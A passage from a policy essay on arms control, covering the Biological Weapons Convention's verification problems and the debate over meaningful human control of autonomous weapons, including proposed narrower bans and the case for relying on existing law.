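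Some Soviet officials apparently believed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, suggested in 2000 that an FBI disinformation operation may have encouraged this belief. The United States had handed part of its main germ-warfare laboratory to cancer researchers, but a suspicious Soviet general could have dismissed that as a cover. Without inspections, the Americans could not prove that they had ended their weapons program.

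In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. The following March the United States asked for an explanation. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, while American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and Meselson was among the scientists who found the Soviet explanation plausible. The Convention provided no inspectors to check either account.

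In 1981 the United States also accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees described a "yellow rain", but scientists later found that samples of it were mostly pollen from bee droppings. The charge lost most of its credibility, although the United States never withdrew it. Within two years the United States had made one accusation that was right and another that was probably wrong, and other governments had no agreed procedure for determining which was right.

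A defector broke the secret open. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites, where their hosts kept them out of some areas and gave explanations they did not believe. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the Convention, and ordered it to stop. He also said that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. (He had been the Communist Party's chief in the region at the time.)

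Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk that year and changed his mind about the tainted-meat explanation. The team mapped the victims' movements and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory. Farm animals had died further along the same line. The team could settle the matter only 13 years after the outbreak, once the Soviet Union had collapsed.

Russia agreed in September 1992 to reciprocal visits with the United States and Britain, but it never opened its military laboratories, and the visits ended within a few years. The US State Department has said since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

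### The inspection protocol of 2001

Member states began negotiating a protocol on inspections in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a complete draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, their most secure laboratories and certain factories. A small inspectorate would have visited randomly chosen declared sites after giving notice. It could also have investigated suspicious sites or outbreaks if a council of member states approved.

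On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said it would not help anyone verify compliance and would do little to deter cheating. He also thought visits would put biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. The United States also worried that some developing countries wanted to use the protocol to weaken export controls on biological equipment.

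Supporters of the draft replied that its purpose was to make cheating riskier, not to guarantee detection. On secrecy, they said that hosts could restrict what visitors saw and that chemical companies already tolerated inspectors. But such restrictions make cheating harder to detect, since a host who can hide a trade secret can hide other things. American negotiators were partly responsible for the draft's weakness, because they had pressed for less intrusive visits.

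An invented example shows that the strength of Mahley's case depends on the size of the programme. A country declares 200 sites, and inspectors visit five at random each year and recognise weapons work half the time they see it. If one site does weapons work, the inspectors have about a 12 per cent chance of detecting it within ten years. If 40 sites do, they have about a 40 per cent chance of detecting at least one in the first year and nearly 80 per cent within three. Random visits would therefore be much better at finding a programme like the Soviet Union's than a small one. But the example assumes that the country declares the sites where it does weapons work, and the Soviet government is very unlikely to have declared its military ones.

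Iraq provides better evidence that inspectors can find a biological programme. After the 1991 war, United Nations inspectors noticed that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents, and the next month, after a senior official defected, it admitted that it had put them into weapons. The inspectors needed four years even though they had rights that only a defeated country would accept. The protocol would have given its inspectors much less power.

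Other governments could have gone ahead without the United States but chose not to. At a review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

### Verification returns to the agenda

The members did not formally take up verification again until their 2022 conference, where they set up a working group on strengthening the Convention. At the conference, Russia accused Western countries, led by the United States, of resisting a verification mechanism for more than 20 years (RTP, *Rússia acusa EUA de bloquear mecanismo de verificação de armas biológicas*). This was a fair enough description of American policy since 2001, though Russia's own closed laboratories were one reason others wanted verification.

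On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). In an October statement to a UN committee, the United States (2025) broadened it to a "suite of trustworthy 21st century tools".

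The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that the United States then published no plan and submitted no paper to the working group. At a lunchtime event in Geneva that December, Thomas DiNanno, who two months later accused China of a secret nuclear test, said that AI might help governments fill in the reports they exchange on their biological activities, flag worrying research and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification at the end but didn't explain what AI would contribute to it.

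These tools could be useful, but the main difficulty would remain: the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon. Fluegel reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible for this reason. Software might detect that a laboratory's purchases do not match its publications, much as inspectors noticed Iraq's imports, but somebody would still have to visit the laboratory, and the accused state would have to let them in. Fluegel nonetheless sees Trump's speech as a chance to draw the United States back into the talks, which may be the speech's main value.

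The working group missed its goal of finishing in 2025. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, covers its meeting in August 2026. By the end, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text. That figure overstates their progress, because the agreement is provisional and any one state can block the whole text. Iran and Russia had objected to the draft in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes an ongoing dispute over exports between states that want easier access to biological technology and states that insist on their right to refuse a sale.

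The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Even an agreement would not produce inspectors, because on verification the draft would mainly create another group to work out possible measures.

### Did the norm hold?

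Guthrie gives the Convention much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. No state is known to have used them in war on any scale since 1945, though secret services have probably used toxins to kill individuals, such as the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov in London in 1978. In the 1990s American officials suspected about a dozen countries of having or seeking biological weapons. In recent years they have firmly accused only Russia and North Korea of having active programmes, while voicing concerns about China and Iran. Such lists are unreliable evidence, since American intelligence was badly wrong about Iraq in 2003, but they do not suggest that states are rushing to acquire the weapons.

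Soviet secrecy is also some evidence that the norm had an effect. The government hid the programme at great expense, so it could not use it to threaten anybody. Without the Convention, it could have kept the arsenal openly, as it did with nuclear weapons, and other countries might have demanded their own.

The norm deserves credit, however, only if some governments saw a use for biological weapons but held back because using or openly owning them would be shameful. Historians have found no evidence of this as strong as Dulles's secret complaints about the nuclear taboo. Nixon's decision is the best-documented case of a government giving up biological weapons, and his reasons were mostly practical.

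Sceptics can argue that armies never much wanted a weapon that may take days to work, depends on the weather and might infect their own side. This would explain non-use without any norm. On this view, most members found the Convention easy to keep, while the one superpower that wanted the weapons ignored it. But the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, which is hard to explain if the weapons had no value. The sceptics' account can hold only if Soviet leaders wanted the weapons solely for an all-out war that never came, or if they let a powerful bureaucracy run on without asking what it was for, and either is possible.

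The ban on possession did not stop a government determined to cheat. The long record of non-use probably owes more to the weapons' drawbacks and the fear of nuclear retaliation than to the Convention. The norm's clearest, though narrower, achievement is that governments that want biological weapons have to hide them.

Russian military archives would show whether this view underestimates the norm's effect. If, for instance, Soviet officers proposed using the weapons in Afghanistan and political leaders refused because of the disgrace, the norm restrained them more than the known record suggests. If no one ever proposed using them, the sceptics are probably right. Advances in biology may provide another test by making the weapons easier to control. The sceptics would then expect new programmes, and without inspectors, other governments might again learn of them only from a defector.

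## Meaningful human control: what it asks and the case for it

A rule of meaningful human control would require people to continue to understand a weapon, decide when to use it and answer for the results. This differs from the bans on gas, germs and nuclear tests, which require governments to refrain from certain activities.

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36 about a contradiction in British policy. In March 2013 a junior defence minister, Lord Astor, had promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. The paper called letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data "only a small technical step", and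 said this would be legal if the system properly assessed the legal requirements.

Both statements could be true if "control" meant only that somebody had programmed and launched the aircraft. Article 36 objected that a person always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so that alone cannot be enough. A few months later, its paper *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) added the opposite case, of a person who is in the loop but controls nothing that matters, because they press a fire button whenever a light comes on and have no other information.

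The full phrase was "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The words "individual attacks" matter because the law of armed conflict requires commanders to judge each attack, including whether the target is military and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. Article 36 (2016) feared that autonomy would broaden what counts as an attack. If a commander could treat a day-long search of a district as one attack, a single legal judgement at the start would cover strikes that nobody had considered.

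The words "over individual attacks" often dropped out as the phrase "meaningful human control" spread. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that people were using the phrase to mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks. A government can control a weapon system by testing it and choosing when to deploy it, without anyone thinking about a particular target.

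### The usual components

Most accounts of meaningful human control start with what the person using a weapon must know. Some artillery shells, for example, search an area for the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strike the first match. Article 36 warned that a tractor or a school bus might also match. The officer who fires such a shell therefore has to know what its sensors respond to and what else is in the area. This knowledge also depends on the weapon behaving predictably, so *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists thorough testing among the common elements of control.

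The user must also be able to intervene and have enough time to understand what is happening. Suppose 12 drones find targets at the same moment and each takes 30 seconds to dive. An operator who needs 10 seconds to judge a target can check three of them. The other nine will strike unchecked, even though the operator has a working abort button for each drone.

Limits on time and area can partly make up for a lack of supervision. A commander's knowledge of a place goes out of date as people move around, and a large area is harder to understand than a small one. Article 36 argued that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer search necessarily means less control, but accepted that a wide stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a much smaller area on land.

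Finally, somebody must be accountable. Article 36 would extend this accountability beyond the commander to the people who build or maintain the weapon or supply information about the target, because any of them may be at fault.

These components add up to an overall level of control, so strength in one can offset weakness in another. Nobody can call back a shell in flight, for example, but its flight is short and the area it searches is small. But no one has said how much of one component is needed to make up for a shortfall in another.

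### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give a more systematic account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from a theory of free will in which people control their actions when those actions respond to reasons. They extend it to actions that people carry out through machines, and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

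The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. A commander who wants to destroy a tank has a reason to stop if its crew surrenders. If the weapon cannot detect the surrender and attacks anyway, its behaviour no longer tracks the commander's reasons.

The tracing condition requires that people can trace the outcome to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understood what it could do and accepted responsibility for it. A weapon could fail this condition if the engineers who understood its software didn't know where the army would use it, and the officer who launched it there didn't know what the software might mistake for a tank. It would then be unfair to hold either the engineers or the officer fully responsible.

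This account explains why the person with the fire button is not in control. It also implies that a weapon could be under control with nobody watching it, if its designers and users had limited it well enough. But it is easier to use as advice to engineers than as a rule between enemies. Governments would have to agree on which moral reasons count. They would also have to decide how much tracking is enough, because every sensor tracks some relevant facts and misses others.

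### The case for a focal point

A strong argument for the phrase "meaningful human control" is that it names a human role and not a technology. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts even landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, since they explode without further human intervention. A ban on weapons that use machine learning would miss landmines, and engineers could evade it by writing a different kind of software. A requirement for human control applies whatever technology a weapon uses, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

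The phrase also builds on a view that many governments already express. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Filling the Empty Box* that it attracted interest immediately, unlike the calls for a complete ban. The ICRC cites a 2022 joint statement by 70 states on the need for human control, judgement and involvement. Many governments therefore do not need to be persuaded that people should keep some role, but negotiators still have to agree on what that role is.

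Supporters can also argue that letting a machine decide to kill is a difference of kind rather than degree. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) finds a precedent in disarmament law, which already bans some weapons that lack human control. Article 36 wrote of a moral line that many people instinctively recognise. It cited a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in which 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and opposition was strongest among troops on active duty.

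That is a fairly thin majority for a line that is supposed to be instinctive. The survey also recorded people's own views, whereas a focal point depends on what people expect others to choose.

A bigger problem is that meaningful human control lies somewhere between two simple rules, where Schelling would expect enemies to have trouble finding the same stopping place. The first rule would require a person to choose every target. Many navies would reject it as too strict, because their ships carry guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could. The second would ban only weapons that operate without any human control. Every government could accept that, but it would forbid almost nothing, since Article 36 itself thought that no state was likely to argue for such a weapon.

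### Can practice fill in the meaning?

Supporters reply that other rules of war were also vague at first. The law forbids attacks that would cause "excessive" harm to civilians. It doesn't define "excessive" with a number, yet military lawyers apply the rule. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, explain that the details of human control were deliberately left open to encourage discussion and agreement.

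Past rules on mines and cluster munitions show that states can make such rules precise. In 1907 states agreed that a drifting naval mine must become harmless within an hour of leaving its user's control, a time limit on a very simple autonomous weapon. The ICRC recounts that they restricted landmines in 1980 and added requirements for fencing, monitoring and limited working lives in 1996. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition seeks a single target and can destroy and deactivate itself.

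But these rules became clearer because diplomats wrote more specific ones, not because armies gradually settled the meaning of a general phrase by using it. Most states decided that restrictions on anti-personnel landmines were not enough and chose a ban in 1997. Tear gas is another discouraging example, since governments still disagreed 50 years after the Geneva Protocol about whether it was a forbidden gas. Practice may eventually settle what "meaningful" means, but the record suggests that someone will have to write much of it down.

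### From a standard to parameters

The ICRC proposes to do this by breaking control into limits that a commander can set before launching a weapon:

- **Targets:** only objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships.
- **Duration and area:** limits on how long and how widely the weapon may search.
- **Scale:** limits on the number of times it may attack.
- **Situation:** use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
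- **Supervision:** a person who can step in and switch it off as far as is feasible, or otherwise a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

It would also ban weapons whose effects users cannot predict, and weapons that target people.

The limit on targets is based on how stable a target's legal status is. A warship remains a military target, but a bus that takes soldiers to the front in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. In August 2026 the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked negotiators to restore this limit, which earlier drafts had included.

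Two uses of a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, show what the limits do. Suppose an army releases one over 5 square kilometres for 20 minutes to destroy air-defence radars. It releases another over 500 square kilometres for 10 hours to destroy vehicles, including trucks that carry troops. Nobody approves the final target in either case.

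The second munition searches 100 times the area for 30 times as long, so a civilian object has 3,000 times as many opportunities to cross its path. Suppose that something resembling a target enters each square kilometre once every 50 hours, and that the munition wrongly attacks one look-alike in 100. The first munition has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of striking a civilian object. If the second found no real target first, it would meet about 100 look-alikes and have about a 63 per cent chance of striking a civilian object.

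These numbers are invented, and both places are assumed to be equally crowded. Searching 500 square kilometres of empty desert could be safer than searching 5 square kilometres of a city. Trucks also have many more civilian look-alikes than radars do, so the real gap would be wider.

The table applies several definitions of control to the two uses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute the third to the scholar Peter Asaro and others, who think an operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

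| | Radars: 5 sq km for 20 minutes | Vehicles: 500 sq km for 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| **A person launches the weapon** | Passes | Passes |
| **Information, action and accountability for each attack (Article 36)** | Passes if the commander has a recent picture of the area | Fails, because the commander cannot know who will be there hours later |
| **A near-time human decision** | Depends on whether 20 minutes is near enough | Fails |
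| **Tracking and tracing (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven)** | Passes if the munition reliably recognises radars and the commander understands it | Fails tracking if it cannot tell a truck of soldiers from a truck of refugees |
| **Limits on targets, area, time and situation (ICRC)** | Passes if there are no civilians nearby and the munition can be stopped or disables itself | Fails, because ordinary trucks are not military by nature |

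The definitions largely agree about these two cases, except for the first definition, which almost any weapon would pass. They help much less with cases in between. If the second munition attacked only tanks, it would meet the limit on targets, but the ICRC gives no maximum area or time. It says commanders must be able to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. Officers might disagree about whether they could do that for tanks in 50 square kilometres over two hours.

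States could agree on figures, and a round one such as 30 minutes might become a focal point. But each government would probably argue for figures that suited its own weapons, as the nuclear powers did when they discussed small tests. A limit that makes sense for a drone over farmland may also make no sense for a mine at sea.

### Does "meaningful" hide disagreement?

The most common complaint about the phrase is that governments can all support it while meaning different things. In a 2015 primer, the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre described one such disagreement, between people who regard human control as a way of complying with the existing law of war and people who regard it as an additional requirement. A government that takes the first view could endorse the phrase without changing anything it does.

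In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that some imprecision is useful when states are trying to agree on rules for a new technology. But she wants existing humanitarian law to set a minimum, so that nobody can use the phrase to weaken the protection of civilians. If rockets are falling on a town, for example, and a person has to approve each interception, some rockets may get through that an automatic system would have stopped. On Crootof's view, human control should not take priority over protecting the town's people.

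Article 36 replied that critics were fixating on the adjective. It argued that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" control would be just as vague until states decided what it required, and that "meaningful" signalled that they still had to decide. This is a good defence of the word, but in making it Article 36 concedes most of the objection. If states have yet to decide what the phrase requires, their support for it is not yet agreement on a limit. Britain's 2013 promise shows that a pledge of human control may rule out very little.

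Researchers could adapt Schelling's exercise with written limits to measure the disagreement. They could give officers from several countries 20 uses like the two above and offer a prize to those whose verdicts matched everyone else's. If the verdicts matched only on the extreme cases, the critics would be right about the current situation. Repeating the exercise after some years of shared training would test the claim that practice can give the term its meaning.

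### Command instead of control

The phrase was still in use in November 2026, when the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control. But Hepworth and colleagues, who work at Australian universities and RAND Australia, want to replace it with "meaningful human command". They argue that control implies constant supervision, which wastes the speed of an autonomous system and fails when the enemy jams its radio link. Their model is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates work out how to achieve it.

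They illustrate this with a story about a robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to ask before taking any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent, the vehicle's message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the decision when the message arrives.

The story is persuasive because the vehicle is saving someone. If a weapon exceeded its limits in the same way, later approval would not help the people it had hit. Mission command also relies on subordinates who understand orders and can be punished for breaking the law. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not apply to machines. They add that commanders may not always be able to predict what the machine will do, and the ICRC would ban an autonomous weapon for that reason.

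A month before the Australian proposal appeared, campaigners commenting on draft treaty text had rejected the idea that command could stand in for control. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that includes Article 36, insisted that chains of command must always be human and that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without meaningful control over it.

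The dispute is partly about what counts as control. Hepworth and colleagues define it as direct oversight, but Article 36 and the ICRC also include limits that a commander sets in advance. The 5 per cent rule is one such limit. These limits can work without a radio link if the weapon shuts itself down on reaching them. The command proposal would also let the machine exceed its limits when it judges that the mission requires it. For a weapon, that permission needs a rule more than any other.

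## Narrower bans or existing law: the alternatives to meaningful human control

Both sides in the argument over command and control want a general standard for all autonomous weapons. Some governments and campaigners prefer bans on particular weapons or targets. The United States, Russia and several others think the existing law of armed conflict is enough.

### No autonomous weapon that targets people

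In August 2026 the ICRC asked negotiators to ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile, meaning the pattern its sensors look for, represents a person. The ICRC doubts that such a weapon could be used in a realistic battle without seriously endangering civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. Human Rights Watch (2026) also wants to prohibit weapons that target people.

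The ICRC's wording closely follows the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which already distinguishes mines that a person chooses to set off from mines that are triggered automatically. The treaty allows a Claymore mine if a soldier sets it off but bans it if a tripwire does. By joining the treaty, about 160 countries have therefore already given up one crude kind of autonomous weapon that targets people.

People who disagree about autonomous weapons have sometimes agreed on this line. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell campaigns against autonomous weapons. In 2019 they and several colleagues proposed a temporary moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people. Their agreement is some evidence that the line is a focal point, although none of them was negotiating for an army.

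Vehicles make the line harder to apply. A weapon that targets tanks would stay legal even though it would kill the crew, because the tank triggers the attack. But Russian soldiers in Ukraine often attack on motorcycles, and a drone that targets moving motorcycles will nearly always find a person in the open. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have disagreed for years about a similar problem, whether the treaty bans anti-vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that someone on foot can set them off.

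The best case for an exception is a sentry gun in a fenced border zone closed to civilians, such as the strip between North and South Korea. But North Korean soldiers have crossed that strip to defect, and a gun that fires at any human shape would shoot them too.

Drafters also have to decide whether a rule covers a weapon because of its purpose or its capability. In September 2026, the Geneva negotiators chose capability for their general definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, their chairman stressed that intended purpose and main function were irrelevant. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that this covers too much, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill someone. A ban on targeting people would need a narrower test, such as the ICRC's, which depends on what triggers the attack.

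### No weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate

The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS negotiated in Geneva, would also ban the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC strongly supports this rule and also wants weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

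Even governments that oppose new law can accept this wording, because existing law already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit. For the same reason, the rule may change very little.

An army would need about 3,000 independent tests without an error to be 95 per cent confident that its drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank less than once in 1,000 encounters. If it ran all of them over summer fields, the results would be little evidence of how the drone performs in snow. After those tests, one government might call the drone's effects predictable while another might demand a winter trial. Predictability is a matter of degree, much like meaningful human control, and the draft gives no error rate or number of tests that would settle the disagreement.

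### Only objects that are military by nature

The ICRC wants to restore the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. This rule would also exclude most weapons that target people, and Article 36 (2025) explained that negotiators had put it into an earlier draft for that purpose. By December 2025 the draft said only "military objects", which could include a bus while it was carrying troops, and negotiators later removed that wording too.

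The words "by nature" make the line much clearer but also more restrictive for armies. Soldiers in Ukraine travel largely in vans, pickup trucks and other civilian vehicles, which a drone limited to tanks would have to ignore. Even tanks are not always lawful targets, since their crews may be surrendering. Many towns in the former Soviet Union also display an old tank as a war memorial, and a drone with poor software might attack it.

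### No machine decision to launch nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone publicly argues for the opposite, and a government that never meant to hand the decision to a machine gives up little by promising not to.

The borderline cases concern what happens before the decision. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The later Lima statement covered only the decision itself. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A government could replace an officer like Petrov with software and still leave the final decision to its president. A president with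 only a few minutes and no other information would be much like the operator in Article 36's example, who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter for use if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, it would give officers in a bunker the authority to launch. A person would still have to act, but only after the system had in effect determined that the leaders were dead.

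No treaty has followed the Lima statement. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to keep people in control of any AI in their command systems, but several of them, including the United States, voted against. In June 2026 President Trump replaced his predecessor's National Security Memorandum-25 and its associated guidance (Edwards 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). That guidance had barred agencies from removing people from the steps critical to a president's nuclear decision. Under a December 2024 law, it is still American policy that carrying out such a decision should require "positive human actions".

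### A minimum size

Russell has suggested that autonomous weapons should have a minimum size and explosive charge. He is concerned that an attacker could release very small weapons in enormous numbers, so that a few people could kill on the scale of a nuclear bomb. Ignoring packaging, a lorry with a 10-tonne load could carry 100,000 drones that weigh 100 grams each, but only 1,000 that weigh 10 kilograms. A minimum weight is also easier to check than human control, because anyone who captures a drone can weigh it.

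States tried a similar rule in St Petersburg in 1868, when they banned explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams to stop exploding bullets while leaving artillery alone. Armies stopped keeping to the weight limit in the First World War, when they began firing lighter explosive shells at aircraft, and modern infantry grenade launchers fire rounds that weigh little more than 200 grams. The principle behind the limit has lasted better, since most lawyers still regard exploding bullets as unlawful against people.

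A minimum charge could also make some attacks worse, because a manufacturer might comply by putting a larger bomb on a drone that still targets individuals, endangering more bystanders. The table compares a hypothetical minimum charge of 1 kilogram with the two limits on targets.

| | No targeting people | Only objects military by nature | Explosive charge of at least 1 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drone with a 50-gram charge that hunts soldiers** | Banned | Banned | Banned |
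| **Drone with a 2-kilogram charge that hunts soldiers** | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| **Drone with a 2-kilogram charge that hunts motorcycles** | Disputed | Banned | Allowed |
| **Drone with a 2-kilogram charge that hunts tanks** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Sentry gun that fires ordinary bullets at intruders** | Banned | Banned | Allowed unless the rule also covers guns |

A minimum explosive charge makes more sense as an additional limit on weapons that an attacker could use by the thousand than as a substitute for a rule on targets.

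### Eight grams or none

Landmines are the closest test of a technical threshold against a total ban. Mines with plastic cases are hard for metal detectors to find, so in 1996 states agreed that new anti-personnel mines must give a signal at least as strong as 8 grams of iron. They also required mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to self-destruct. Up to a tenth may fail to do so within 30 days, but no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

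These rules make mines easier to clear, and anybody with a metal detector can check the first of them. But a mine with 8 grams of iron injures a child who steps on it just as badly as one without. Campaigners thought the rules far too weak, and in 1997 most governments signed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

The treaty banning anti-personnel mines worked well for a long time. Its members destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the legal trade almost disappeared. The United States never joined, but it has barely used anti-personnel mines since 1991. It stopped exporting them in 1992, but agreed in November 2024 to send some to Ukraine.

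Russia's invasion of Ukraine then led five of its neighbours to leave the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine announced it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a country at war complete its withdrawal. The departing governments mostly argued that they could not give up a useful defensive weapon while Russia kept it. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty.

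The withdrawals fit the interest view best, because mines had become more useful to these countries while the rule was as clear as ever. All five remain bound by the 1996 rules, so their new mines still have to be detectable. Those rules gave the governments an existing limit to fall back on, although Schelling's argument suggests that there is no obvious place to stop once "no mines" fails. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also include a fallback, with a ban on targeting people and limits on area and time for states that refuse the ban.

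### Banning a weapon before armies want it

In October 1995 states banned laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies had hardly begun to use them. China had shown one at an arms fair that year, and the United States was developing another, which it cancelled. The United States, Russia and China later joined the ban, and no army is known to have used such lasers widely.

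The ban on blinding lasers covers one harm and leaves armies free to use lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. It doesn't apply if a lawful laser accidentally blinds someone, or to "dazzlers", which impair sight only temporarily. Even a ban that allows no blinding lasers relies on a numerical threshold, because the treaty defines blindness as seriously disabling when a person's sight is worse than 20/200. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to read what most people can read at 200 feet.

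The ban on blinding lasers proves that governments can act in time, as campaigners against autonomous weapons often argue. But those lasers were easy to give up because ordinary weapons could already do most of what they did. Autonomy helps an army keep fighting when the enemy jams its radios, and many armies want it. A ban on small weapons that hunt people would be more like the laser ban than a ban on all autonomous weapons would, though the resemblance weakens with every year that armies spend building these small weapons.

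### The case for existing law

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate accepted that human control matters but said that states should decide the "specific forms and methods" of that control. India warned against stigmatising new technologies. The week before, Türkiye had stated for the record that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct control.

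These governments have a serious legal argument, because the law already requires attackers to spare civilians, avoid excessive harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. States that have joined the relevant treaty must also check whether they can use new weapons lawfully. A loitering munition that can be harmless to civilians over an empty desert can be deadly to them over a market, so a rule about how to conduct an attack may protect people better than a ban on the munition.

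Autonomy might also save civilians. The United States argued in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that autonomy could help commanders notice civilians, aim more accurately and stop weapons from exploding when they miss. Machines don't panic or want revenge. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Some of them reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded it climbing.

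Machines also make mistakes. In 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait misidentified a British aircraft as an incoming missile, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. Neither case shows how a fully autonomous weapon would compare with a soldier, because people and machines worked together in both.

A lower error rate would not necessarily mean fewer deaths either. Suppose soldiers make 100 attacks and wrongly hit civilians in two of them, an error rate of 2 per cent. If autonomous weapons had an error rate of only 1 per cent but made 1,000 attacks because each one was so cheap, they would wrongly hit civilians in ten. They might still save lives if the extra attacks replaced artillery fire on towns, but supporters of autonomy would have to show that armies use them this way.

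### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The best-known national rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service explains that people need not control the weapon by hand, but must take a broader part in deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

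The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before troops receive them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attack are exempt, but only if they target equipment, not people. So even the United States, which favors relying on existing law, is more cautious in its own policy about weapons that target people.

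The United States promoted a similar approach abroad in its 2023 Political Declaration on the military use of AI. Nearly 60 governments had endorsed it by late 2024, but Russia and China had not. Under the declaration, which is not legally binding, states should use "appropriate care", provide training, test their systems and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The first version, from February 2023, also included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version that November omitted it.

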